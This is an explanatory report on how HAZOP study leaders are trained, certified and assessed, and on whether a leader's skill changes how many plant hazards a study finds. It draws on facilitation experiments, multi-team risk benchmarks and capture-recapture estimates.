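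### Four companies that trained their own leaders

Classroom ratings only decide who gets a coach. Bridges describes what came next at four companies, and the proportion who passed varied a lot.

At United, a petrochemical site of about 600 employees, 15 process engineers took the five-day course. The instructor chose the best eight and coached them for two weeks, during which they led and recorded three studies. Four qualified as leaders and three as scribes. At a gas plant in Pakistan, the instructor coached all 15 graduates for five days each and certified four leaders and four scribes, who were to coach the others as needed. Yansab, a larger petrochemical site, wanted people only for studies of small changes. Thirty engineers took a course of two and a half days, and the instructor then coached each of them for another two and a half days. All passed except one, who had too little experience.

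The fourth company, Cabot, makes specialty chemicals in 42 plants and trained about 100 people. It first planned to train staff in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method for judging whether the safeguards against a given accident are strong enough, but decided to train study leaders instead after reviewing its existing hazard studies. The reasoning is sound because LOPA starts from the accident scenarios identified in a hazard study, so it cannot assess any that the team missed.

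These accounts show that companies can produce certified leaders this way and roughly how long it takes, but not that the leaders find more hazards. Bridges writes that United's certified staff have made sure each study "was performed well", but his firm trained, coached and certified them.

United could have provided better evidence. Bridges calls the studies from its original construction projects poor, and the trainees redid studies of existing units under his firm's supervision. Where a unit had both an original and a redone study, the two could be compared, but he gives no count of what the second team found that the first had missed. Such a count would still need careful interpretation, because the second team could draw on experience of running the plant and probably on the first team's report.

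Companies also have trouble keeping the leaders they train. Within five years, United had lost a few to promotion and replaced only some of them. According to *Developing Process Engineers into Effective HAZOP/LOPA Facilitators*, a 2015 conference abstract, many oil and gas companies have built in-house teams and then found that people's skills didn't suit the role or that they were eager to move to other work. Bridges reports that some organisations pay their top experts as much as a vice president to keep them.

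### New Zealand's unit standard

To meet NZQA's unit standard 27243 for HAZOP leaders, last revised in 2021, a candidate must know the technical requirements for leading a HAZOP study, analyse the preparation for one, and lead one in a workplace. NZQA recommends starting with an easier unit, *Demonstrate knowledge of Hazard and Operability (HAZOP) studies in the workplace* (2021), which covers what an ordinary team member should know.

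The first outcome calls for more engineering knowledge than IEC 61882 specifies for a leader. Candidates have to explain how heat exchangers, pumps, valves and control systems fail. The second includes a good test of judgement, since candidates must describe three situations that suit a HAZOP study and three that don't. Someone who knows only how to run the method would struggle with the unsuitable ones.

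The third outcome comes closest to what happens in a HAZOP meeting. The candidate marks up the nodes, applies the guide words, and deals with any "non-ideal situations" that arise. NZQA's examples include a dominant personality, a defensive design engineer, quiet team members, fatigue and a lack of time. The criterion covers only the situations that arise, so a candidate may earn the credit without facing any.

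NZQA does not state that the assessor must attend the meeting. An assessor could perhaps rely on the worksheet and a supervisor's account, and so learn little about how the candidate treated a defensive engineer. The assessor needs an engineering qualification, membership of a professional engineering body, or a science degree with practical engineering experience. Experience of leading HAZOP studies is not required. Bridges, by contrast, doubts that a non-expert can judge the skill at all.

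Most of the criteria also require the candidate to act "in accordance with organisational requirements", meaning the employer's documented policies and procedures. A company with a thorough HAZOP procedure therefore sets a harder test than one with a single page of instructions, for the same credit. EEA's *Update on the development of the Occupational Health and Safety Skills Standards* reports a plan from April 2023 to replace, over time, the 31 unit standards in the group that includes 27243. EEA doesn't name a successor to the unit.

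### Baybutt's scheme and the certificates on sale

In *Competence of PHA Teams* (2014), Paul Baybutt of the consultancy Primatech starts with selection. He divides a leader's critical attributes into technical ones, such as expertise in the method and project management, and personal ones, including impartiality, high stamina, the team's respect, and a personality strong enough to drive the study without being overbearing. He concedes that ideal people are unlikely to exist. A plant may have only one process engineer who can join the team, and the leader then has to manage that person's shortcomings.

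Baybutt suggests assessing these attributes through oral or written tests, demonstrations and observation of the person at work. He thinks some abilities, such as reading people, are harder to assess. He considers aptitude and personality tests desirable for prospective leaders, but warns that they may put engineers off joining a team. He also says companies wrongly accept reading a book on the subject, serving as a team member or scribe, or attending a short course as proof that someone can lead.

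The last item fits poorly with his own firm's catalogue. Primatech's *PHA Essentials for Team Leaders* takes five half days and ends with a "certification of training to satisfy OSHA's requirements for PHA team leaders". Given OSHA's letter, the certificate is at most a record that an inspector may choose to look at. In a more demanding Primatech course, *Process Hazard Analysis (PHA) for Team Leaders*, participants take turns leading a team while an instructor gives feedback, which is better practice but still takes place in a classroom.

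Baybutt wants outside organisations to certify leaders based on their academic qualifications, experience, facilitation skills, work products, training, references and an examination. An assessor could judge facilitation by watching a live study, but Baybutt doesn't require this. Primatech's *How to Tell Your PHA/LOPA Facilitator is Competent* goes further and calls certification the easiest way for a company to be sure a leader is competent. It describes certification as a check of credentials plus a standard examination. Primatech admits that a review of someone's past study might not reveal their people skills. An examination might not reveal them either.

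Process Improvement Institute (PII) takes almost the opposite view of certificates issued by others. Its *PHA/HAZOP Leadership Certification* describes certification as mostly a way for the certifier to make money, and holds that only an expert who watches and coaches someone can determine proficiency. PII's own course gives 70 per cent of class time to practice, which the firm still considers too little to judge proficiency. The firm counts more than 7,000 graduates and has certified about 150 people as proficient, or roughly 2 per cent. Most graduates presumably never had a coach from the firm, so the rest did not necessarily fail. The figure of 150 is also hard to reconcile with Bridges's paper, which mentions hundreds of certified leaders out of 5,000 trained, unless the two sources count different grades.

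Risktec's *HAZOP Leader (TÜV)* course, scheduled for Dubai in November 2026 at £2,400, leads to a TÜV Rheinland certificate after three and a half days of teaching and an exam. Candidates need at least five years' experience in HAZOP, including time as team member, scribe and facilitator, and a degree or an equivalent level of responsibility. They must show leadership skills in class activities before sitting the four-hour exam, which is half written answers and half multiple-choice and short questions. The certificate expires after five years. Risktec says this is the only HAZOP leader training in the world that an accredited body certifies. Accreditation means that the certifying body follows ISO 17024, an international standard for bodies that certify people. This is a useful check on how the body runs its tests, but it doesn't guarantee that they measure the right things.

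Other certificates require less. Risknowlogy's *Gain the Skills to Lead HAZOP Sessions with Confidence* is a self-paced course of about 12 hours. A mark of 60 per cent in its examination earns a "Specialist" certificate, and 85 per cent earns a distinction. Risknowlogy's leader grades also require an assessment and a professional review. All 19 of Bridges's trainees would have earned a distinction on the course's scale, but they sat a different examination, so the marks may not be comparable.

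| Scheme | What it tests | Does anyone watch the candidate lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | Experience, course performance, real studies and their reports | Yes, an expert does so for days or weeks of real meetings |
| NZQA, unit 27243 | Technical knowledge, preparation, leading a study at work | Not necessarily; the candidate must lead a study, but the unit does not require the assessor to attend |
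| Baybutt | Seven criteria, including facilitation, work products, references and an examination | Optional; he lists observation as one way to assess people |
| Risktec, HAZOP Leader (TÜV) | Experience, class activities, four-hour examination | Yes, in class |
| Risknowlogy, Specialist | Examination | No |

Chemical engineers' professional bodies have not settled how to judge whether a HAZOP leader is competent. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Process Safety Competency* (2018) defines four levels of competence, from awareness to mastery, and applies them to 24 roles, from plant operator to board chair. Hazard study leader is not one of those roles, and the guide does not define certification processes.

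### Do better ratings mean better studies?

A limited search found no study that compares leaders' certificates, examination marks or ratings with the quality of the studies they later led. Baybutt concludes in his slides that companies need performance metrics to correlate the results of hazard studies with their assessments of competence. Primatech's *Competency Requirements For PHA Teams*, a summary of his 2015 journal paper, describes the metrics as a way to validate the selection criteria but reports no results from using them.

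Deciding what to measure is difficult. Baybutt explains that accidents are a poor guide because catastrophic ones are too rare to provide enough data and their details are often too complex for any study to foresee. He suggests four other measures: the average time a team takes to identify a scenario, the number of scenarios relative to the plant's size and complexity, departures from the study guidelines, and audit findings.

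The first two have the same weakness as a count of worksheet rows. The third measures compliance with the guidelines, which even an unimaginative study can achieve. Audits look more promising, but only if the auditor can recognise a good study, and the criteria for that are also unsettled. *Ensuring HAZOP Quality*, a 2012 conference abstract, insists that good and bad studies exist and argues that too little effort has gone into defining the difference.

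PII may be in the best position to attempt a first check, by testing whether its class ratings predicted which graduates its coaches later passed. If it has kept its score sheets, it has marks and ratings for thousands of graduates, and its coaches have watched some of them lead. But coaches usually take only the top-rated graduates, so PII could learn little from the records about how the others might have done. The Pakistani plant would be more informative because the instructor coached all 15 graduates whatever their rating. However, 15 people is a small sample, and the coach's verdict is an opinion about the leader that doesn't measure how many hazards the team missed.

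## How a leader's skill could change what a study finds

A leader's skill could affect which of a plant's hazards the team finds and records in its report.

In BSI's two-pump example, pump A might need several minutes to start on cold mornings. Material B would then reach the reactor first, and the reactor could explode. This hazard gets into the report only if the leader asks a question that brings it up, such as LATE applied to the transfer of A. Someone in the room must also know how the pump behaves in winter and say so, perhaps just after the designer has explained that both pumps start together. The scribe must then write that the pump starts late. If the worksheet reads "pump A fails to start", the engineer who follows it up may fit an alarm that ignores a short delay.

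### The share found as a product

Let Q be the chance that a question prompts the hazard, K the chance that someone present knows of it, S the chance that this person speaks, and R the chance that the scribe records it correctly. Then:

Share found = Q × K × S × R

The figures below are invented and only show how the arithmetic works.

| Step | Well-led study | Poorly led study |
|---|---|---|
| Q: a question prompts the hazard | 0.95 | 0.85 |
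| K: someone present knows of it | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| S: that person speaks | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| R: the scribe records it correctly | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Share found | 65% | 40% |

In a plant with 60 real hazards, the first team would report about 39 and the second about 24. The studies differ by only 5 to 15 percentage points at each step, which a visitor to the meetings might not notice, but the losses compound. If the weaker leader learned only to get people talking, raising S to 0.85, the share of hazards reported would rise from 40 to 49 per cent. Improving only the recording would raise it from 40 to 42 per cent.

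Bridges and Massello (2024), in *Optimizing PHA-HAZOP while maximizing brainstorming*, estimate that every team misses 10 to 20 per cent of the accident scenarios that another team would catch. They draw on more than 8,000 studies that they and their colleagues ran. The true loss is probably larger, because two teams can miss the same hazard.

### Twelve ways to lose a hazard

Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, draws on his experience at a New Zealand safety company to list twelve ways a study can go wrong. He doesn't link them to steps like these, so the matches in the middle column are approximate.

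| Feltoe's failure mode | Step it mainly harms | One of his remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Study turns into a design review | Q | Review the design first, or postpone the study |
| Not enough time | Q | Involve the leader early in estimating the hours |
| Team starts solving problems | Q | Leader stops the discussion once the problem is clear |
| Incomplete or inaccurate information | Q and K | Leader asks about the drawings beforehand |
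| Lack of management support | K | A senior manager signs off the report |
| Dominant personality | S | Leader directs questions to particular people |
| Defensive design engineer | S | Leader explains the purpose before starting |
| Budget pressure to find nothing | S | Leader resists it |
| Poor minutes | R | Appoint a scribe who understands the discussion |
| Poor facility | All | Use a quiet room on site and forbid interruptions |
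| Team tiredness | All | Finish early and take regular breaks |
| Poor leader | All | Set a competency standard that includes an audit |

### Questions, pace and fatigue

Feltoe writes that leaders are often told how much time a study will get rather than asked, and that engineers who have flown in from abroad add to the pressure to finish. If the time is plainly too short, he wants the leader to start with the most important systems, examine them properly and list whatever the team did not reach. Somebody can then schedule another session for the rest, whereas a leader who speeds up will seem to have covered the whole plant.

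Bridges and Massello think most studies are too slow and miss hazards as a result. They estimate that 80 per cent of catastrophic accidents happen outside routine operation. Yet many companies do not study start-up, shutdown or on-line maintenance thoroughly, because studying normal operation has used up the time. A faster leader could therefore raise Q by asking questions that a slower one never reaches.

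Some of their time-saving rules carry risks. They advise leaders to ask for the consequence first and to move on if it is too minor to matter, which they say can save 35 per cent of the meeting time. A team that followed this rule could miss the gas blow-by scenario, in which the harm is downstream. They also want the leader to press for a judgement of risk as soon as the team understands the scenario. Baybutt (2015), in *Psychology of Decision Making in PHA*, warns that hazard teams tend to "satisfice", accepting an answer that is good enough and no longer looking once they have one good reason for it. He blames time pressure, boredom and difficulty concentrating for long periods.

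Bridges and Massello intend their rules only for good leaders who have done at least five substantial studies. If that limit is justified, a rule that saves a skilled leader time can cause a less skilled one to miss hazards, which is a reason to expect skill to affect what a study finds.

Fatigue affects every step. To limit it, Feltoe suggests working from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m., with a break after the first hour and a half and then every hour, and running a five-day study across a weekend. Bridges and Massello repeat older guidance that teams should meet for no more than four or five hours a day, so Feltoe's day may be a little long. If a leader carries on until six, the worksheet will still be filled in, with the same guide words for the last parts as for the first, so the guide words won't show that the team was tired.

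### Knowledge in the room

The leader influences K mainly by choosing the team and keeping it together. Bridges and Massello halt the meeting if the senior operator or the process engineer leaves. Feltoe lets the leader excuse people whose skills a part does not need, but he doesn't count people who are merely "available on request" as team members. People on call will not notice a deviation that nobody mentions. An electrician, for example, could explain what a power cut does to both pumps, but only if someone in the room had thought of a power cut.

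People also forget what they know. Western Australia's Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, in *Human factors in the HAZOP process* (2024), recommends bringing written records of past incidents to the sessions. It also suggests setting aside time at the start of each session for ideas people had after the last one, since some people need time to think before they can imagine something new. This takes a few minutes and probably suits quiet team members particularly well.

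### Getting people to speak

A dominant member can make others withdraw, and Feltoe expects the leader to deal with this even if that member is the leader's boss. He suggests directing questions to other people and giving the dominant member a job such as scribing. As scribe, that person would talk less but would control the wording of the record, so the study might gain at S and lose at R.

Feltoe describes defensive designers who explain, for each deviation, why it can't happen. He suggests that the leader open by saying that the team assumes the design is perfect and will now try to break it, with the designer's help. He finds that engineers who are new to the method soon warm to it, while those who are defensive by nature remain difficult to work with.

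People sometimes keep quiet even when nobody is being difficult. The department describes "authority bias", a tendency to trust an expert whatever the expert says, and "groupthink", in which people agree to keep the peace. It advises appointing a leader who is as impartial as possible and whom the team feels comfortable speaking in front of. A plant manager could know the method perfectly and still make the team uncomfortable about speaking.

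Leaders can also bias the team. Baybutt applies "anchoring", the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information offered, to the leader's suggestions. If the leader remarks that a late start is unlikely, the team will judge its likelihood based on that remark. He therefore wants leaders to hold back their views until the team has given its own. He adds that even people who know about biases cannot detect them in their own decisions, though they can learn to spot them in others. A leader who listens and does not argue is well placed to spot the team's biases.

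His other remedy is a devil's advocate who challenges whatever the team proposes. Primatech's *Cognitive Biases in PHA* adds that this person may privately agree with the view they are challenging. A team member would be better for the job than the leader, who would have to argue and stay neutral at the same time. Baybutt's slides apply general psychology to hazard teams but report no measurements of such teams, so they support the theory but don't test it.

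Anchoring seems particularly likely in a revalidation, although Baybutt does not discuss that case. The team may see the old worksheet first, and a team that goes through it row by row will tend to correct what is there. If the earlier team recorded by exception and never discussed a late start, there will be no row to prompt a discussion of it. Bridges and Massello generally recommend projecting the notes during revalidations, because it seems to speed them up when the team does not need to brainstorm much. But the team can't know in advance how much brainstorming it needs. A cautious leader could have the team examine two or three parts from a blank worksheet and then compare the result with the old one. If the new rows contain hazards that the old study lacks, the team needs to examine the remaining parts from a blank worksheet too.

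### Writing it down

Massello and Bridges (2018), in *The art of PHA Scribing*, estimate that a scribe may have to reduce 10,000 words of discussion about a complex scenario to about 100. A scribe who does not understand the process has to tidy up the notes afterwards, and may introduce errors or drop key details. In their example, a team studying contaminants at the front end of a gas plant remarks that the consequence is in the "cold box". A scribe who knows where that is can link the two places in the record without stopping the meeting.

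A leader who doubles as scribe has to do all this while running the discussion. Massello and Bridges accept the arrangement for small studies but recommend a separate scribe once the meetings last more than four hours in total. They claim this cuts meeting time by 30 to 50 per cent. They also prefer seven people for two days (14 person-days) to six people for four (24 person-days). While the leader types, nobody asks the next question and the others start to daydream, so Q and S probably fall as well as R.

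Experts disagree about whether the team should see the notes as the scribe types them. Feltoe and Rausand favour projecting them. Bridges and Massello oppose this for new studies, because people start editing the text and stop thinking about the plant. They report that teams with projected notes found 15 per cent fewer scenarios than equivalent teams without them, though elsewhere in the paper they treat 15 per cent as an upper limit.

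By the model's rough estimate, if the scribe already records 90 per cent of hazards correctly, a perfect record would raise the share found by about 11 per cent, which would not make up for a 15 per cent loss in the discussion. If the scribe records only 70 per cent correctly, projecting the notes could be worthwhile. Bridges and Massello nearly agree, allowing that projection may be necessary when the leader and scribe both lack experience.

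### Where the multiplication fails

The formula is exact only if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. S, for example, has to be the chance that a person speaks about a hazard they know of and the leader has asked about. Someone who averaged each of the four chances over all hazards and multiplied the results would be assuming that the steps are independent. They usually aren't, because hazards that are easy to ask about also tend to be ones that people know and are happy to discuss.

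Suppose half of the 60 hazards are familiar, with chances of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95 for the four steps. The other half are obscure, with chances of 0.75, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.85. The averages are the same as for the poorly led study above, but the team finds 47 per cent of the hazards instead of 40. It finds 77 per cent of the familiar ones and only 18 per cent of the obscure ones. So the simple product can understate how many hazards a study finds overall, and it does not show how few the study finds of those that nobody would have thought of without it.

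The steps also don't always happen in order. An operator may mention the cold mornings before anyone asks, and a hazard missed under LATE may come up under NO. Both would raise the share of hazards found. Adding guide words should raise Q, but a longer study tires people and may lower K and S enough to outweigh that gain. Balancing these effects is part of the leader's skill, and a table of four separate chances cannot represent it.

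### The case that other things matter more

A sceptic can accept the whole model and still think that the leader makes little difference. A leader's questions only extract knowledge, and Feltoe points out that the knowledge will not be there if managers have not selected the right team. If K is 0.60, even a perfect leader with a perfect scribe finds only 60 per cent of the hazards. Changing the invented figures can even reverse the result. A poor leader whose team has a K of 0.95 finds 51 per cent of the hazards, while a good leader whose team has a K of 0.55 finds 42 per cent.

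A leader's skill in the meeting also cannot make up for missing drawings or later uncontrolled design changes. Feltoe writes that layout drawings and 3-D models are not usually available at the time of the study, so the team cannot assess hazards that depend on the physical layout. He considers the study of an area meaningless if engineers later change its design without control.

Feltoe's account of the most common failures also favours the sceptic. In his experience, most of the twelve failures he lists are infrequent. The two common ones are too little time and a poor or missing design review before the study. Both depend mainly on project managers, and he expects that addressing them would bring a significant improvement. About half of the twelve start outside the meeting room, including problems with the quality of the information, the budget and management support.

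Bridges and Massello also write that a good study is "very dependent" on how well a company manages process safety in general. Their firm sells leader training, so they have a commercial reason to emphasize the leader instead, which makes this claim somewhat more credible.

Good leaders may also work mostly at good sites, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of their skill. Maher and Black (2019), in *Avoiding Quality Pitfalls for HAZOP/LOPA Sessions and Documentation*, observe that every study is unique because of its team, its leader and the unit's history and past upsets. A simple comparison could instead understate the leader's effect if a company sent its best leader to its most troublesome unit, where the team would miss more hazards than an average team at an easy one.

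Feltoe's own remedies could support the view that the leader matters, since they have the leader check the drawings, help estimate the time and postpone a study of an immature design. But the leader can do this only if the manager agrees. A manager with a fixed start-up date may replace a leader who recommends postponement with someone more obliging, and in that case the manager is the decisive factor.

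### What would tell the two views apart

The clearest test would be to have several leaders each run studies at several plants. An organiser would assign the leaders at random and fix the hours, drawings and team in advance. Each leader would need a fresh team at each plant, since a team that had already studied the drawings would remember the hazards. Each plant would also need a list of hazards from an independent source, such as faults that the organiser had planted in the drawings. If the same leaders' teams found more hazards at every plant, the difference would come from the leaders. If every leader did well at the same plants and badly at the others, it would come from the plants, as a sceptic would expect.

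A test that fixes the hours and the team would measure only a leader's skill in the meeting. Good leaders also choose their teams and negotiate the time, and a second version that let them do both would show how much this preparation adds.

Before a study, a company could ask each team member to write down privately the hazards that worry them and give the list to someone outside the team, who would compare the lists with the worksheet afterwards. If a hazard is on a list but not in the worksheet, someone in the room knew about it, but the right question was not asked, the person did not speak up, or nobody recorded it. The leader has the most influence over these steps. If a hazard that was on nobody's list later appears in operation, it is more likely that the team did not know about it, though a good question might have reminded someone. Writing the lists would probably also make people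 more willing to speak, which would improve the study being measured.

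## Experiments on facilitated groups and repeated hazard analyses

A limited search found no experiment comparing the number of hazards found by HAZOP teams whose leaders differed in skill. Most of the results were practitioners' accounts, such as Feltoe's list of failure modes.

In the closest controlled studies, psychologists and management researchers have run meetings with and without a facilitator and compared the results. Safety researchers in Europe have also had several teams analyse the same chemical plant. Such repeated analyses can be used to estimate how many hazards no team found.

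### Facilitators and the number of ideas

Many experiments on group discussion use brainstorming, in which people produce as many ideas as they can and leave criticism for later. Osborn, who promoted the technique in the 1950s, claimed that it considerably improves the number and quality of a group's ideas. Researchers usually test this by comparing a group whose members talk to each other with a "nominal group" of the same number of people working alone, whose lists they combine after removing duplicates. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming*, counted 22 such experiments, and the nominal groups did better in 18 of them.

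In *Improving the Creativity of Organizational Work Groups*, a review for managers, Thompson (2003) reproduces one of their own results. The last row below is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Group talking face to face | Same number of people working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 28 | 74.5 |
| Share that independent experts judged good | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Good ideas | 2.5 | 9.5 |

People working alone had nearly four times as many good ideas. Diehl and Stroebe's third experiment cast doubt on the explanation that a major cause was people in groups holding back for fear of what others will think. In their fourth, they manipulated "production blocking", which happens because only one person can speak at a time, and found that it accounted for most of the loss of ideas in groups. Thompson explains that people waiting to speak forget their ideas or decide not to mention them, and find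 it hard to think of ideas while listening to someone else's.

Blocking should also affect HAZOP teams, because they work by talking. Practitioners usually attribute silence to a dominant member or a defensive designer, but blocking can occur without either. An operator who starts to think about cold mornings while the designer is describing a valve may lose the thought, even in a friendly meeting. Blocking is also simpler to remedy. Thompson reports that groups produce more and better ideas when everybody stops talking now and then to write, and that brief pauses without writing can work almost as well.

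According to Thompson, trained facilitators can bring a group up to the level of a nominal group. They keep people to the rules, help them keep track of ideas, and stop the group from settling at the pace of its least productive member. Groups that have had several productive sessions with a facilitator also remain highly productive in later sessions without one. If that holds for hazard studies, a company with one expert facilitator could have her lead the first week of a long study and then hand over to someone less experienced. It would also complicate any experiment in which the same team works under a good leader and then a poor one, because the team would carry good habits into the second half.

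A facilitator who closed a gap as wide as the one in the table would multiply a group's ideas by 2.7, but a better HAZOP leader is unlikely to have nearly that much effect. Under IEC 61882 every team already has a leader, so the manager is choosing between a good one and a mediocre one, whereas the research that Thompson summarises concerns what a trained facilitator adds to an ordinary group. The guide words also keep people on the question, which is part of a facilitator's job. However, a really bad leader, who argues with the operator and decides in advance what is credible, could be worse than no leader, and these comparisons don't cover that case.

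### Does it matter who facilitates?

The experiment that comes closest to addressing facilitator skill is *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes* (Anson, Bostrom and Wynne, 1995). In it, 48 groups designed a coordinated production strategy in a meeting and then carried it out. Some groups had a human facilitator, some had a group support system (software for running meetings), some had both and some had neither. The task resembles a hazard study in that the group's plan could succeed or fail when its members put it into practice, whereas brainstorming experiments normally end when a judge has rated the ideas.

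Groups with a facilitator worked together better and felt more cohesive, but they did not perform significantly better. This is some evidence that facilitators do not improve performance, but the experiment was small and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If half the groups had a facilitator, it compared 24 groups with 24 others, and a test of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call large.

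Anson and colleagues also found, in supplementary analyses, that the effect of facilitation on groups' outcomes depended on the quality of the facilitators. This is the only result here that bears on whether one facilitator is better than another. It may explain the weak average effect, if good facilitators helped and poor ones didn't. But running extra analyses after a weak main result gives researchers more chances to find a pattern by luck, so this finding deserves less weight than the main comparison. Confirming it would require repeating the experiment with facilitators sorted by skill beforehand.

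Meetings improved without a clear gain in performance, which is a problem for anyone who judges a HAZOP leader by how the team felt. Thompson adds that most brainstorming groups are confident of their productivity, and that people often take credit for other people's ideas. A team that says a study went well is probably right about the atmosphere but knows much less about what it overlooked.

### Prompts, briefings and notes

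Guide words are prompts, and some experimental evidence supports prompting. *Causal Relationships in Creative Problem Solving* describes an experiment with 61 groups of four people. Some groups brainstormed freely, while the others used one of three versions of directed brainstorming, in which prompts steer people's attention to particular aspects of the problem. On both tasks, groups with prompts produced more solutions that raters judged highly creative, and their solutions had a higher average rating. The three versions also differed significantly from one another.

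The advantage of prompts over free discussion is evidence for the method more than for the leader's skill. Anyone can read out NO, MORE and LATE, so even a weak leader should get part of the benefit. The differences among the three versions in *Causal Relationships in Creative Problem Solving* are more relevant to skill, because they imply that the form of the prompt matters, and the leader decides that form. Crawley changes it when he asks what happens if a particular pump trips instead of asking about "no flow". However, the raters scored creativity, and a hazard such as somebody leaving the drain valve open would score badly but could still kill people.

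The team's preparation may also matter. In *The Effects of Training on Brainstorming*, Blomstrom (2000) gave group members about 7 or 15 minutes of training. Trained groups produced more ideas than untrained ones, although nominal groups still outperformed groups that talked. If one leader's teams regularly find more hazards than another's, the reason might be the leader's talent for drawing out quiet operators, or it might be a clear 15-minute briefing, which the company could film and show to every team. An experiment to separate the two would have to give all the teams the same briefing.

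Research on idea generation also bears on the dispute about whether to project the scribe's notes. Thompson writes that recording all ideas in full view greatly improves brainstorming, because groups waste time repeating ideas they can't see. Bridges and Massello's experience with projected worksheets suggests otherwise. Both may be right, because an idea on a flip chart is a few words that nobody bothers to edit, while a worksheet entry can run to a hundred words, with a cause, a consequence and a name attached. A leader could keep the worksheet off the screen and use a whiteboard to list the deviations already discussed.

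Bridges and Massello's rule of halting the meeting if the senior operator or the process engineer leaves also conflicts with the brainstorming research. Thompson and a colleague found that groups which swapped one member for a newcomer produced more ideas, and more varied ones, than groups that stayed the same. Such a swap does no harm when the task needs no special knowledge. In a hazard study, though, the person who leaves may be the only one who knows how the plant runs at night, so Bridges and Massello are surely right about those two people. The finding better supports bringing in a fresh specialist on the third day.

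Thompson also says that groups produce more ideas when they see how their output compares with that of other groups. A HAZOP leader should not use this technique, because it gives the team a reason to raise its count by splitting "pump A stops" into five rows.

### Where hazards differ from ideas

Nominal groups do well in brainstorming because each person can think of a complete idea alone. Identifying a hazard often takes knowledge from two people. In the two-pump example, the operator knows that pump A is slow to start on cold mornings, and a chemist knows that B must never reach the reactor before A. Working alone, the operator might write "pump A slow in winter" as a nuisance, and the chemist might write "excess B" without a cause. The pooled list would then contain both parts of the explosion scenario without connecting them. So the advantage of working alone probably does not fully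 carry over to hazard studies.

In the nominal group technique, people write down ideas alone, share them in turn, discuss them and finally rank them. Thompson reports that it "overwhelmingly outperformed" ordinary brainstorming. In a HAZOP study, the leader could give everyone two minutes to write in silence at the start of each part, collect the notes, and then use the guide words to look for what the notes left out. For a plant with fifty parts, the silent writing would take an hour and forty minutes in all. This seems worth a trial, though it would weaken one advantage of the guide words, which is that people consider each question before they have settled on an answer.

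People may also fail to use knowledge they already have. Thompson describes an experiment by Gick and Holyoak, who asked people how to destroy a tumour with a ray that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different angles, and about 10 per cent of people find it. The figure was 41 per cent among people who had just read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, so most of them still missed the connection.

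This is a useful warning for leaders who circulate accident reports before a study. An engineer who read last week about a gas blow-by accident at a refinery may not think of it when the drawing shows a different liquid and a different tank. The leader will probably get more out of the report by asking, when the team reaches the relevant part of the plant, whether a similar accident could happen there.

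### Several teams, one plant

Researchers have set up repeated analyses of real plants to find out how much risk estimates depend on who makes them. Eleven teams from several EU countries took part in the Benchmark Exercise on Major Hazards Analysis between 1988 and 1990. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report that the teams' final results differed very widely and that the organisers could not trace why in enough detail.

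An entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes one participant's sensible plan for tracing the sources of differences between risk analyses. The participant would run a risk calculation package called SAFETI in a fast mode and again with more carefully prepared data, and the Dutch housing ministry would independently run the fast mode. Differences between the two fast runs would then be due to the teams, and differences between the participant's own two runs would be due to the method. The entry gives no results, and the plan concerns calculation, which comes after a team has defined the hazards. A HAZOP version would be harder to arrange, because people who study a plant twice remember what they found the first time.

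The ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) was a second attempt. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, describe how seven teams analysed the same ammonia store, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for road tankers. The teams came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a regulator. They made one two-day visit to the site and could ask the staff questions.

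Each team chose its own way of identifying hazards. Some methods worked down from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it, while others, including HAZOP, worked up from deviations and failures. Some teams used standard checklists based on past accidents and studies. The coordinators found that teams that ranked scenarios by both likelihood and consequence could reach completely different conclusions from teams that considered consequences alone. The teams that considered likelihood agreed well on the ranking, even though their estimates of how often each accident would happen differed widely.

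This comparison does not prove that hazard studies depend on who leads them. Every team differed from the others in its method, members, national tradition and leader, and with seven teams and at least four differences, nobody can isolate the leader's effect. The widest numerical disagreements also arose after the hazard identification, because the teams agreed on a set of scenarios at a workshop before they started to calculate. Their disagreement about how often a hose breaks therefore does not show whether a team would have identified that hazard.

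The design also removed much of what a leader does. The coordinators collected the plant documents, gave every team the same information, and settled open questions by common assumptions. In an ordinary study, a good leader notices an out-of-date drawing that a poor one misses, but in ASSURANCE both would have had the same drawings and the same answers. The teams' lists should therefore have been more alike than those of seven teams left to gather their own information. The project also left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, and it looked for accidents likely to cause damage beyond the site boundary. Teams probably agree more about an obvious candidate, such as the rupture of a large tank, than about a valve that someone leaves open during a shift change.

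Lauridsen and colleagues usefully distinguish uncertainty about things that nobody knows from "operational" uncertainty, which arises from the choices of the analyst or team. Their examples include where to draw the boundaries, which hazard identification method to use, how complete to make the analysis under practical constraints, and what experience the analysts bring. IEC 61882 gives most of these decisions to the HAZOP leader, alone or with the project manager. Any effect of a leader's skill on a study is part of operational uncertainty, and ASSURANCE is decent evidence that operational uncertainty as a whole is not small.

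They also recall an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which the error range each team gave for its answer was much narrower than the spread between the teams' answers. Each team was overconfident, but this became clear only when the answers were compared, and HAZOP teams don't give an error range at all.

### Estimating what both teams missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same arithmetic, called capture–recapture, works on two lists of hazards.

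Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B, working separately on the same plant, finds 30. When someone compares the lists, 20 hazards appear on both. Team B has therefore found 20 of A's 40, or half. If B is just as good at finding the hazards that A missed, then B has found half of all the hazards in the plant. Since B found 30, the plant has about 60. In symbols, if the teams find a and b hazards and have m in common:

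Estimated total = a × b / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Team A found 40 hazards and team B found 30, with 20 in common, so together they found 50 different hazards. The estimated total is 60, which means both teams missed about 10. On that estimate, A found 67 per cent of the hazards and B found 50 per cent, which can't be worked out from either team's report alone.

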